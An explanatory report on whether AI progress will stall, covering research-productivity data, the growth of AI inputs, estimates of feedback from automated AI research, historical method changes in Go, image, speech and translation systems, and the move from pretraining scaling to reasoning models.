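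According to the OECD, the dispute over the benchmark in these estimates centres on whether constant research effort should be expected to produce constant proportional gains. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* makes a similar objection. Going from 2,300 transistors to 4,600 counts the same as going from 8 billion to 16 billion, because both are doublings. If we count transistors added per researcher instead, productivity rose more than 100,000-fold between 1971 and 2014.

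This is a fair objection to the general claim that ideas are getting harder to find. It matters less for forecasting whether an exponential trend will continue, because such a trend consists of proportional gains. It also doesn't hold for corn, where yields grew by about the same number of bushels per acre each year, so the absolute gain per researcher fell more than twentyfold too.

Effort is hard to measure too. Chip companies also pay for research on power consumption and reliability, which a transistor count doesn't reflect, so the 18-fold figure may be too high. The cause of the decline is also in dispute. Works in Progress' *Scientific slowdown is not inevitable* describes the popular explanation that researchers make the easiest discoveries first. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* argues for a cause other than scarcer ideas. Companies and universities could reverse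 the decline if it comes from how they organize research, whereas a shortage of easy discoveries would be permanent.

The objection most relevant to the question of successors is that productivity may fall within each line of research while new lines keep opening. This probably happened in DNA sequencing for a while. For four years after the switch to parallel sequencing, costs fell about four times as fast as before, so productivity must have risen unless research effort also quadrupled.

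Bloom and colleagues anticipated this objection and looked at American public companies, which can move from one product to another. Research productivity fell in most of them too. Chips are also a good test because the industry changed its circuits, insulation, transistor shapes and light sources along the way. The 18-fold rise in research effort includes much of the work of developing those methods, so keeping the trend going took more effort even though new lines of research opened.

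### How fast AI's inputs are growing

Effort in AI has grown far faster than it ever did in chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collect estimates of the main inputs:

| Input | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the largest training runs | 4–5 times | Since 2010; few data after 2024 |
| Total supply of AI chips | 3.3 times | Recent |
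| Staff at leading AI companies | 2–3 times | 2023–2025 |
| Revenue of leading AI companies | About 3 times | Recent, with outliers |

They also cite an estimate that *algorithmic efficiency* triples each year, meaning that developers need a third as much training compute to reach a given level of ability. For their calculations, they assume that research effort, which combines staff and computing power, has also tripled each year. In the model above, that makes β about 1, so each doubling of algorithmic efficiency requires a doubling of effort, compared with a 14 per cent increase for chips.

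If effort stopped growing, the rate of algorithmic progress would halve in about 11 months, compared with 15 years for chips. The real delay would probably be longer, since laboratories have unused ideas and unfinished projects. But the difference still makes sense, because a trend that depends on fast-growing effort slows quickly when that growth ends.

Growth can't continue at this rate for long. A company with 5,000 employees that grew 2.5-fold every year would have almost half a million after five years. Training runs have also been growing faster than the supply of chips, at 4.5 times a year compared with 3.3. At those rates, the largest run's share of all AI computing power would rise tenfold in about seven years. In 2024, final training runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute and experiments used the rest, so there was some room for final runs to take a larger share.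 Eventually, though, training runs can grow no faster than the chip supply.

Cunningham and colleagues name power, capital and the growth of the wider economy as possible limits. If computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year and chips become 40 per cent more energy-efficient each year, which is roughly the recent pace, electricity use has to grow about 2.4-fold a year. After five years, an industry that started at 20 gigawatts would need nearly 1,500 gigawatts, about three times the average consumption of the United States. New chip factories and power lines also take years to build, so money can't remove these limits quickly.

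Money may run short first. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent roughly $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, much of it on data centres, which was over 50% more than in 2024. Like the cost of a single training run, that spending can't keep growing so fast for long. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the AI companies themselves depend mostly on outside investors. Those investors can change their minds much faster than new power stations can be built.

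If inputs grew more slowly instead of freezing completely, progress would slow but not stop. Training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency triples, so their product, "effective" compute, grows 13.5-fold. If each grew only 1.5-fold a year, effective compute would grow 2.25-fold. Measured AI capabilities have risen by about the same amount for each tenfold increase in compute, so progress would continue at a little under a third of its former pace.

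### Can AI systems supply the missing effort?

AI companies may not need to find all these researchers, because AI systems can do some of the research. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicts that automation will expand each leading laboratory's effective workforce from a few thousand to tens and then hundreds of thousands. People often call this automation *recursive self-improvement*, although they use the term for anything from AI helping with research to AI doing all of it.

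The best-known evidence comes from AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its model, Claude, progressed from writing short snippets of code to writing entire files. According to Anthropic's figures, as reported in *RSI Is the New AGI*, Claude wrote 80 per cent of the company's code, up from less than 5 per cent before Anthropic previewed its coding tool, and code output per person rose eightfold. These figures measure only code, and an engineer who produces eight times as many lines has not necessarily learned eight times as much about how to train a model.

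The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models why the difference matters. Research consists of many tasks, and slow ones hold back the rest. A parameter θ sets how strongly they do so. At θ = −1, which is about the median estimate across hundreds of scientific and technological fields, overall output is a harmonic mean of the tasks, an average that stays close to the lowest values. If machines already do tasks that account for a share x of research spending and become λ times as productive, progress speeds up by a factor of

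[1 − x × (1 − λ^(−1/2))]^(−2)

With x at one third, an eightfold improvement makes research about 1.6 times as fast. Even infinitely productive machines would make it only 2.25 times as fast, because people would still have to do the remaining tasks. Jones, an economist, points out that a computer can invert a matrix in a minute that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economics has not sped up nearly as much.

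Automating additional tasks helps much more. If AI took over a quarter of the tasks that people now do, it could at most quadruple the rate of progress. If it took over 90 per cent, the maximum speed-up would be 225-fold. For a tenfold speed-up, AI would have to take over about half of the human tasks, however good it is at them. Jones also expects the initial gain to be larger than the long-run gain wherever progress makes further progress harder.

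His argument is weaker for fields that consist almost entirely of thinking, such as pure mathematics and software design, where he accepts that AI could multiply progress enormously. AI research is partly like this, but it also requires experiments, which need chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether extra research labour can make up for a shortage of compute. One version of their model implied that it can, but a version that allowed for experiments growing along with the largest models implied the opposite. If the second version is right, a limit on chips would also limit what automated researchers could achieve.

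### How strong is the feedback?

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the whole loop, in which better AI improves algorithms and better algorithms produce better AI. They ask when progress would accelerate even if the number of human researchers and the supply of compute stopped growing. This happens if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

- The return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They put it at 1, since both are assumed to triple each year.
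- The percentage by which research productivity rises when AI capabilities rise by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks.
- The number of index points gained from each proportional increase in algorithmic efficiency, which they put at 6.5 per unit of its natural logarithm.

Since 1/6.5 is about 0.15, each index point would have to make research 15 per cent more productive. They estimate from engineers' reports of how much AI helps that the actual figure has been around 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. The strength of the loop is then 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6. On these figures, AI is not yet driving its own acceleration, though they think the feedback is getting stronger.

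The result depends heavily on the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of algorithmic progress, and putting each of them into the formula gives quite different answers:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per index point | Strength of loop at 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times (pretraining, largest models) | 0.83 | 18% | 0.5 |
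| 3 times (pretraining, used in the paper) | 1.00 | 15% | 0.6 |
| 3.5 times (all stages of training) | 1.14 | 13% | 0.7 |
| 10 times (all stages of training) | 2.10 | 7% | 1.2 |

Under the highest estimate, the loop is already strong enough. The 9 per cent is just as uncertain, because it is based on engineers' estimates of their own productivity. In a note for METR (2026), an organization that measures AI capabilities, two of the co-authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

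The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, is more sceptical. He expects very fast progress by the standards of other technologies, but thinks the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which implies a strength of only 0.1 to 0.2. He admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

A loop weaker than 1 can still help keep a trend going. In the model above, a loop of strength L makes a slowdown take 1/(1 − L) times as long. If all other inputs stopped growing, algorithmic progress would halve in 11 months without the loop, and in a little over two years with Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of 0.6. With Naam's figures it would halve in 12 to 14 months, so AI would make little difference. Both results assume that the feedback keeps its current strength.

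AI may well not keep speeding up its own development. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will probably improve some parts of model training much more than others. As with extra processor cores, the parts that have not improved then limit the overall gain. Some parts also have little room to improve. Software that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can improve at most twofold. But AI could learn to do the parts of research that now hold progress back, such as choosing which experiments are worth running, and this would strengthen the feedback loop.

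Full automation would not guarantee a runaway process either. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) describes a system that improves itself forever, but each improvement is half the size of the last, so its intelligence never more than doubles. Toby Ord adds in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the time needed for each round of self-improvement quickly approaches zero. Large training runs currently take weeks or months.

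The existing trend probably already includes some of the help from AI. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Naam suggests that researchers may need better AI just to maintain the pace, much as the chip industry needed more engineers for every doubling. If he is right, a forecaster who extrapolates the trend and then adds a further speedup for automated research counts the same effort twice.

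## How did AI change methods before large language models?

Before large language models, AI consisted mostly of separate programs for separate tasks, and each task had its own scores. For a few tasks, the scores cover the years both before and after a change of method. Current systems far exceed the results described here, which are useful only as evidence of how progress slowed and restarted.

### Computer Go

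In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 board and try to surround territory. Amateur ranks run from 30 kyu, for a beginner, up to 1 kyu, and then from 1 dan up to 7 dan. Professionals are ranked separately, from 1 to 9 dan. Programs also have Elo ratings, in which a player rated d points higher is expected to win a fraction 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of games. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, equate one amateur dan with about 230 points, or a 79 per cent chance of winning. A weaker player can start with a handicap of roughly one extra stone for each rank of difference.

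Early Go programs relied on hand-written knowledge about good moves and shapes. In chess, a program could look several moves ahead and score each position largely by counting pieces. Looking ahead is harder in Go, because a position has about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess. Four moves ahead, that means about 3.9 billion sequences in Go and 1.5 million in chess. Scoring was an even bigger problem, because a stone has no fixed value. Programmers struggled to find any reasonable formula for the value of a board position, according to *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (2017). GNU Go, which relied on hand-written knowledge, played at about 10 kyu, the level of a moderately experienced amateur (Plaat, *Learning to Play*, 2026).

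In 2006 researchers introduced *Monte Carlo tree search*, which does without a formula for scoring unfinished games. It repeats four steps:

1. The program starts from the current position and follows the most promising moves among those it has already tried.
2. When it reaches a position with untried moves, it adds one of them.
3. It plays the rest of the game with random moves.
4. It records the win or loss for every move on the path it followed.

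When time runs out, the program plays the move it has tried most often. In the first step, it measures how promising a move is by

w/n + C × √(ln N / n)

where w is the number of wins in n trials of the move, N is the number of trials of the position before it, and C is a constant. The second term favours moves with few trials. Suppose move A has won 60 of 80 trials and move B 12 of 20. With C = 1, A scores 0.75 + 0.24 = 0.99 and B scores 0.60 + 0.48 = 1.08, so the program tries B next even though A has won more often.

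Random games suit Go because players only add stones and a full board is easy to score. But game researchers had believed since the 1950s that a program must not miss any move, in case it led to a deep attack, and the new method skipped moves deliberately. Plaat, who was one of those researchers, recalls how strange this seemed. Within a few years, programs using the method reached 2 to 3 dan, eleven or twelve ranks above GNU Go. In March 2012 the program Zen beat a 9-dan professional, Takemiya Masaki, with a four-stone handicap, and it also reached 6 dan in fast games on an online server, according to the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs*.

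Progress then seems to have slowed. Plaat puts the ceiling at 4 to 5 dan, despite much effort to get past it. In 2013 Crazy Stone beat another 9-dan professional, again with a four-stone handicap, and the next year it lost a match without a handicap to a strong amateur. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a 2013 survey by Grace, found gains of about one rank a year up to then, so any plateau could not have begun much before then and would have lasted about three years.

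Diminishing returns were visible sooner. In the tests Grace collected, doubling the number of random games added about 100 Elo points, and less for programs that already ran many. Wolf (2011) argued in *A Dynamical Systems Approach for Static Evaluation in Go* that the pure method, without added Go knowledge, would not reach professional strength on large boards in the foreseeable future. He was probably right about that method, but DeepMind reached professional strength four years later by combining it with deep neural networks.

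DeepMind's AlphaGo had one network that proposed moves and another that estimated who was winning. Silver and colleagues first trained the move network on 30 million positions from human games, until it predicted the human's move 57 per cent of the time (the best earlier result was 44 per cent). A copy of this network then improved by playing against versions of itself, and they trained the second network on games the improved copy played against itself. AlphaGo kept the tree search but used the first network to choose which moves to explore. To judge a position, it averaged the second network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated game.

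| Date | Method | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2000s | Hand-written knowledge | About 10 kyu |
| A few years after 2006 | Monte Carlo tree search | 2–3 dan |
| 2012 | The same, refined | Up to 6 dan; beat a 9-dan professional with four extra stones |
| October 2015 | Tree search with deep networks | Beat a 2-dan professional, Fan Hui, 5–0 with no handicap |
| March 2016 | The same, with further training | Beat a 9-dan professional, Lee Sedol, 4–1 with no handicap |

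Running on a single machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs. It also won 77 per cent of its games against Crazy Stone after giving it four extra stones, which puts AlphaGo about five ranks ahead. At the earlier pace of one rank a year, that is five years of progress in one step. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, Brundage quotes the president of the British Go Association on the "large, sudden jump in strength", but doubts that AlphaGo clearly beat the trend once the extra people, data and hardware are taken into account. Grace had found that most Go programs came from individuals, pairs or university groups, so part of the jump may have come from a rich company entering the field.

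### Image recognition

From 2010 to 2017, researchers competed each year to build programs that labeled photographs from a large collection called ImageNet. They trained the programs on about 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. A program made an error if the right label was not among its five guesses.

The first winners used features that people had designed. One common type, SIFT, describes a small patch of an image by the directions in which its brightness changes. The program combined thousands of these descriptions, and a separate statistical method learned which combinations belonged to which category. A deep network also learns the features themselves. The kind that replaced these methods, the *convolutional network*, slides small filters across the image. Training adjusts the filters, and later layers combine the patterns that earlier layers find.

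The competition's organizers list the entries up to 2014 in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the later winners:

| Year | Winning error rate | Winner's method |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | Hand-designed features |
| 2011 | 25.8% | Hand-designed features |
| 2012 | 16.4% | Deep network (best other entry: 26.2%) |
| 2013 | 11.7% | Deep networks |
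| 2014 | 6.7% | Deep network |
| 2015 | 3.57% | Deep network |
| 2017 | 2.25% | Deep network |

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto built the 2012 winner, now known as AlexNet. It was the only deep network entered that year, and nobody had entered one in the first two competitions, according to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019). A year later, the vast majority of entries used deep networks.

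The best hand-designed entry did slightly worse in 2012 than in 2011, but this is weak evidence of a plateau because it covers only three competitions and the organizers changed some of the categories between 2010 and 2012. The speed-up afterwards is much clearer. The winning error rate halved about every 21 months from 2012 to 2017. By then it was below a trained person's error rate of roughly 5 per cent, and the organizers retired the task because there was little left to measure.

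### Speech recognition and translation

Speech recognition had already changed methods once before deep networks arrived. Sutton (2019) recounts in *The Bitter Lesson* that in the 1970s, statistical systems beat systems built on expert knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. The statistical systems used *hidden Markov models*, which treat speech as a chain of sounds that nobody observes directly. The model gives each sound a probability of following the one before and a probability of producing the recorded audio. The system then looks for the most likely words.

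Telephone conversation was hard for these systems to transcribe. IBM's systems got about 43 per cent of words wrong in 1995 and 15.2 per cent in 2004, but the best results hardly improved for the rest of the decade. In 2012 the speech researcher Roger Moore, whom Grace cites, thought that error rates in conversational speech were levelling off at 20 to 50 per cent (a range that presumably included harder recordings, such as meetings). Moore had earlier extrapolated how the transcription of news broadcasts improved with more training data, and estimated that reaching zero errors would take between 600,000 and 10 million hours of recordings, or 68 to more than 1,100 years of continuous speech.

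In 2011 a team at Microsoft kept the hidden Markov model in its speech recogniser but used a deep network to match the audio to sounds. With the same training data, the error rate on a standard test fell from 23.6 to 16.1 per cent. IBM's 2004 system had done at least as well on similar recordings, but it was much more elaborate and used far more data. IBM then adopted deep networks and cut its error rate to 8 per cent in 2015 and 5.5 per cent in 2017. Professional transcribers had error rates of 5 to 6 per cent. IBM's training data had stayed at roughly 2,000 hours of speech since 2004, so very little of its improvement came from more recordings.

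Machine translation followed a similar course. Researchers score it with BLEU, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how closely a translation's word sequences match those of human translators. The computer scientist Ernest Davis told Grace's correspondent that he was not impressed by a gain from 35 to 37 until a colleague explained how hard it was to gain two points. On a standard English-to-French test in 2014, the best statistical system scored 37.0 and a new neural system scored 34.8. In 2016, a neural system from Google scored 41.2. The *transformer*, the network design behind today's language models, began as a translation system in 2017 and scored 41.8.

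According to Davis, software for vision and language generally levelled off well below human ability, after which further gains were "extremely difficult and extremely slow". Grace concluded that many areas of machine learning had steeply diminishing gains in accuracy. AI Impacts later noted that the findings in Grace's survey stop at 2013 and that machine learning had progressed faster since. The survey also quotes an email in which Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, described how the AlexNet result had stunned vision researchers. By 2013, deep networks had already beaten the older methods on images and in Microsoft's speech tests, but it would still have taken some confidence to expect the same in translation.

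### Why neural networks had to wait

In his email, LeCun described AlexNet as "my good old convolutional net" with a few tricks and a very efficient program for running it. The basic idea went back much further, to the late 1950s, when the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the *perceptron*, a network that adjusted the strength of its connections as it saw examples. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, the *New York Times* reported that the perceptron would one day walk, talk and be conscious of its existence.

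In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved limits on what a single-layer perceptron could learn. In the best-known example, a perceptron with two inputs can't learn to output 1 only when exactly one input is 1. A perceptron with inputs x₁ and x₂ outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than a threshold t, and 0 otherwise. It must output 0 when both inputs are 0, so t can't be negative. It must output 1 when only one input is 1, so each weight must be greater than t. But then w₁ + w₂ is greater than 2t, and therefore greater than t, so the perceptron wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are 1.

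A second layer solves the problem, but no way to train one was widely known, and most researchers turned to hand-written rules. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized *backpropagation*, which works backwards from the error at the output to calculate how much each connection contributed to it. Others had found versions of it earlier, and *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) traces the idea to 1963 and 1976. By 1989 LeCun had trained a convolutional network to read handwritten digits, so most of AlexNet's components existed 23 years before it won.

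Neural networks mainly lacked computing power. They need huge numbers of simple multiplications that can run side by side, but ordinary processors worked through instructions more or less one at a time and fetched data from memory through a narrow channel. Hooker notes that researchers had called for parallel hardware in the early 1980s. Several groups built special machines in the following years, but many of these suited the logic programs then popular, and the chips meant for neural networks had too few buyers to pay for their development. Graphics processors (GPUs), which chipmakers had developed for video games and other graphics, solved the problem. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognized cats. By Hooker's account, another team did the same job a year later with two cores and four GPUs.

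Researchers also lacked data. LeCun's digit network learned from about 7,300 small images, while AlexNet had 1.2 million photographs. Nobody could have collected and labelled that many in 1989, because there was no web to take them from. AlexNet's techniques mattered too, especially *dropout*, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that it doesn't just memorize the examples. But better techniques would not have helped much in 1989 without the data and the chips.

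This case fits poorly with the idea that a bottleneck attracts the effort to remove it. Specialists had identified the bottleneck and some tried to remove it, but gamers paid for the hardware that finally did. A forecaster in 1990 could have known that neural networks needed cheap parallel chips and still have had no good way to predict when they would arrive.

### Were the AI winters stalls?

People often treat the AI winters (about 1974–1980, and 1987 into the 1990s) as plateaus. If they were, AI programs should have improved little in those years. Computer chess has one of the longest performance records for checking this.

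The AI winters are not visible in chess ratings. Grace's survey includes one estimate that programs gained about 40 Elo points a year from 1960 to the early 1990s, and another that they gained a fairly smooth 50 points a year from 1985 to 2007. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* also describes fairly regular progress since 1951. In the middle of the first winter, the chess master David Levy decided that programs had become good enough for him to play a formal match against one. The best programs were rated about 2,000 in 1980. In 1997, during or just after the second winter (people disagree about when it ended), IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, who was rated about 2,800.

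Chess was unusually well protected from losses of government support, however. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) found in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* that chess programs' ratings rose by 242 points for every tenfold increase in computing power between 1957 and 2019. Programs used about 38 per cent more computing power each year, which corresponds to 34 of the 37.6 points they gained in an average year. Most of the gain therefore accompanied faster machines, which the chip industry kept producing whatever governments thought of AI. Chess also had sponsors such as IBM, which wanted the publicity of beating a champion.

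*Expert systems*, the commercial hope of the 1980s, probably did stall. These programs applied hundreds or thousands of if-then rules that engineers had collected from specialists, such as doctors who diagnosed infections. Transformer points out that the rules left out whatever the doctors could not put into words. Adding rules also made a system harder to maintain. The stall is hard to measure because expert systems have no common score, but companies lost interest in the late 1980s, and the market for the special computers that ran many of these systems collapsed.

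Machine translation had its own winter after 1966, when an official American report found it slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators, and the government cut off most of the money. There are no comparable scores from those years either, but a field with so few researchers can't have progressed quickly. Speech recognition had the opposite timing from what one would expect. IBM's error rate fell by almost two-thirds between 1995 and 2004, starting while AI was still out of fashion, and then stalled after AI had begun to recover.

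The AI winters were therefore mainly slumps in funding and in confidence in AI. Performance suffered in fields that depended on that funding, while chess programs, which ran on hardware that other industries paid for, kept improving. A future collapse in AI investment would probably hurt performance more than the earlier ones did, because AI companies now pay for much of the development of the chips they use.

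### What usually won

Sutton sees the same lesson in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers build their own knowledge of a task into a program, which helps at first and then stops helping. Programs that use more general methods, based on search or learning, eventually overtake it because they can use growing computing power. He calls the lesson bitter because it makes much of the researchers' careful work unnecessary.

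The four cases support Sutton fairly well, though human knowledge was more useful than his summary suggests. AlphaGo started from human games, and Silver and colleagues found that its search worked better with the network that imitated people than with the stronger one that had practised against itself. They suspected this was because people consider a wider range of good moves. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned without human games and became much stronger than AlphaGo, so Sutton's rule eventually held for Go too. Convolution also builds in human knowledge, namely that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in a picture, and researchers kept using it after the change of method.

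Hooker explains the same history differently. She argues that a method may beat a better one because it suits the available hardware and software. Her example from 2019 is the *capsule network*, a design meant to handle rotated objects better, which ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on the chips that AI researchers normally used. She admits that nobody can know how a failed idea would have done on other hardware. If she is right, general methods have won partly because they fit the chips, and a successor that needs a different kind of chip could take a long time to succeed, however good it is.

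The rule also gives no date for a successor's arrival:

| Task | Flat stretch in the best scores | Successor's wait from first working version to the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Go | About 3 years, from 2012 | About 1 year, from the first good move-predicting networks in 2014 |
| Image recognition | Unclear; at most a year or two in the competition | 23 years, from 1989 |
| Speech recognition | About 7 years, from 2004 | About 20 years, from the first combined neural and statistical systems around 1990 |
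| Translation | Slow gains, no clear stop | About 2 years, from 2014 |

The table covers only tasks on which a successor arrived, so it can't show how often none does. It does show that progress can continue during a long wait for a successor. While neural networks were out of favour, researchers kept improving other methods. In American government tests of face recognition, programs failed to match two photographs of the same person 79 per cent of the time in 1993, but only about 1 per cent of the time in 2006. Some of that gain came from better photographs, and none of it required a deep network.

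## What happened when gains from larger training runs were reported to slow in 2024?

From 2020 to 2024, AI companies improved their language models mainly by making pretraining bigger. In November 2024, several news organizations reported that the newest and largest models were disappointing the companies that built them. Two months earlier, OpenAI had started selling a model that relied on a different method.

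### Diminishing returns from the start

During pretraining, a model reads a passage and gives a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or a piece of one. The *loss* is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better predictions, and a loss of 2 corresponds to a typical p of about 13.5 per cent.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how the loss fell as they enlarged the training run. When they used computing power as efficiently as possible, it followed

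L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where C is training compute and C₀ is a constant. Halving the loss therefore takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or about a million times the compute. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend bending at the top of their range, though they noted that it would have to flatten before the loss reached zero.

Their formula has no floor, so it treats the whole loss as reducible. But even a perfect model couldn't predict every word that people write. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), from DeepMind, therefore used a formula with a floor:

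L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of *parameters*, the adjustable connection strengths in the network, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, and the other letters are fitted constants. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), both exponents should be about 0.35. If N and D each grow with the square root of compute, C, the reducible part of the loss falls as C^(−0.175), so halving it takes only about 50 times the compute.

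That is less encouraging than it looks, because scaling can remove only a little of the loss. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), which refitted DeepMind's data, estimates that the loss cannot fall below a floor of about 1.82. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, its formula gives a loss of 1.97, of which only 0.16 is above the floor. Ten times the compute would cut that 0.16 by a third but the total by less than 3 per cent. The exponent is also unsettled. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) returned to an estimate of roughly 0.05 using a different set of models, and found similar values when it allowed for a floor.

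Changes in loss don't translate directly into changes in ability. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) found that as loss gets lower, smaller decreases bring larger improvements in task accuracy. A forecaster who looked only at loss would therefore have underestimated what the models could do.

### The supply of text

Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any extra compute on a larger network. Based on their fit, they recommended using ten times the compute to train a model 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text. Based on its own fit, DeepMind recommended increasing both by a factor of 3.2. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that Kaplan and colleagues had extrapolated from the early stages of training, and that this favoured large models trained briefly.

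DeepMind tested its version by training Chinchilla with the same compute as its earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla was a quarter of the size, learned from more than four times as much text and performed better. The whole gain came from dividing the compute differently between model size and training text. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends, puts Chinchilla about seven points above Gopher on its Capabilities Index, although estimates for models that old are very uncertain.

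The new recipe also used up text faster. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and text grows with its square root, companies need about 2.1 times as much text every year, and the amount people write doesn't grow that fast. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimated that training sets would match the stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. It could happen slightly earlier if companies train small models on more text than the formula recommends, which they have good reason to do because small models are cheaper to run. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* found that the loss of one small model was still falling at 10,000 tokens per parameter, 500 times DeepMind's recommended ratio of about 20.

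Pretraining could continue for a while after new text ran out, because developers can train models on the same text more than once. Researchers led by Niklas Muennighoff found in 2023 that up to four passes worked almost as well as fresh text. Villalobos and colleagues suggested three longer-term remedies: AI-written text, learning from other kinds of data, and methods that learn more from each token. *Fast and Simplex* (2025) gives the shortage of good text as a reason to redesign the network. Progress on AI-written text has been mixed, and Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) reports that such text is still not replacing real text in pretraining.

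### From o1 to GPT-4.5

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely available *reasoning model*, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI's announcement charted scores on a mathematics competition, which rose steadily both with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent reasoning. The full model, o1, solved 74 per cent of the problems at the first attempt, compared with 12 per cent for GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading conventional model.

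The reports of a slowdown came two months later. On 9 November *The Information* reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Some employees thought it was not reliably better at programming. On 11 November Reuters reported that Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's three builders and a co-founder of OpenAI who had since left, thought the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. Bloomberg then reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that there was no wall. At a conference that December, Sutskever compared training data to a fossil fuel, because there is only one internet, and predicted that pretraining as people knew it would end.

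The newspapers relied mostly on anonymous employees, and Sutskever was raising money for a company that planned to take a different approach. But OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, so others could test it. The table gives scores from the version of the Epoch Capabilities Index downloaded on 1 September 2026. The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

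| Release date | Model | Reasoning model? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | No | 126.2 |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | No | 126.5 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 130.0 |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | Yes | 135.8 |
| November 2024 | GPT-4o, latest version | No | 129.4 |
| December 2024 | o1 | Yes | 142.7 |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 139.7 |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | No | 137.6 |
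| April 2025 | o3 | Yes | 147.1 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Yes | 150.0 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | 153.1 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | Yes | 158.6 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Yes | 162.5 |

GPT-4.5 scored eight points higher than the latest GPT-4o and two points above the trend for models without reasoning, so larger pretraining runs were still producing gains. But o1, released ten weeks earlier, scored five points higher than GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 also cost 30 times as much as GPT-4o per input token and 15 times as much per output token.

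It was also a little unfair to compare Orion's improvement over GPT-4 with GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3. By outside estimates, GPT-4 used about 70 times as much training compute as GPT-3, while Orion, released as GPT-4.5, used perhaps 10 times as much as GPT-4. If gains depend on the logarithm of compute, Orion's improvement should have been only a little over half as large as GPT-4's.

Specialists had known for years about the method that came next. Google researchers showed in January 2022 that language models did better at arithmetic and logic problems when they wrote out their steps, and in 2023 OpenAI published work on rewarding each correct step. The change was very quick compared with neural networks' takeover of image recognition, which took more than twenty years. The new method required no new chips, and the companies that needed it already had the money and staff to develop it.

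### How a reasoning model improves

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks works in a loop:

1. The developers give a pretrained model a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known solution or a piece of code with tests.
2. The model writes several attempts, each with its own reasoning.
3. The program marks each final answer right or wrong.
4. The training process adjusts the network to make the text of the better attempts more likely and the text of the worse ones less likely.

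GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, scores each attempt as (r − mean)/s, where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the mean and s are the average and standard deviation of r across all attempts at the same problem. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, each success scores +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all 16 fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, so the pretrained model has to succeed occasionally before reinforcement learning can help it.

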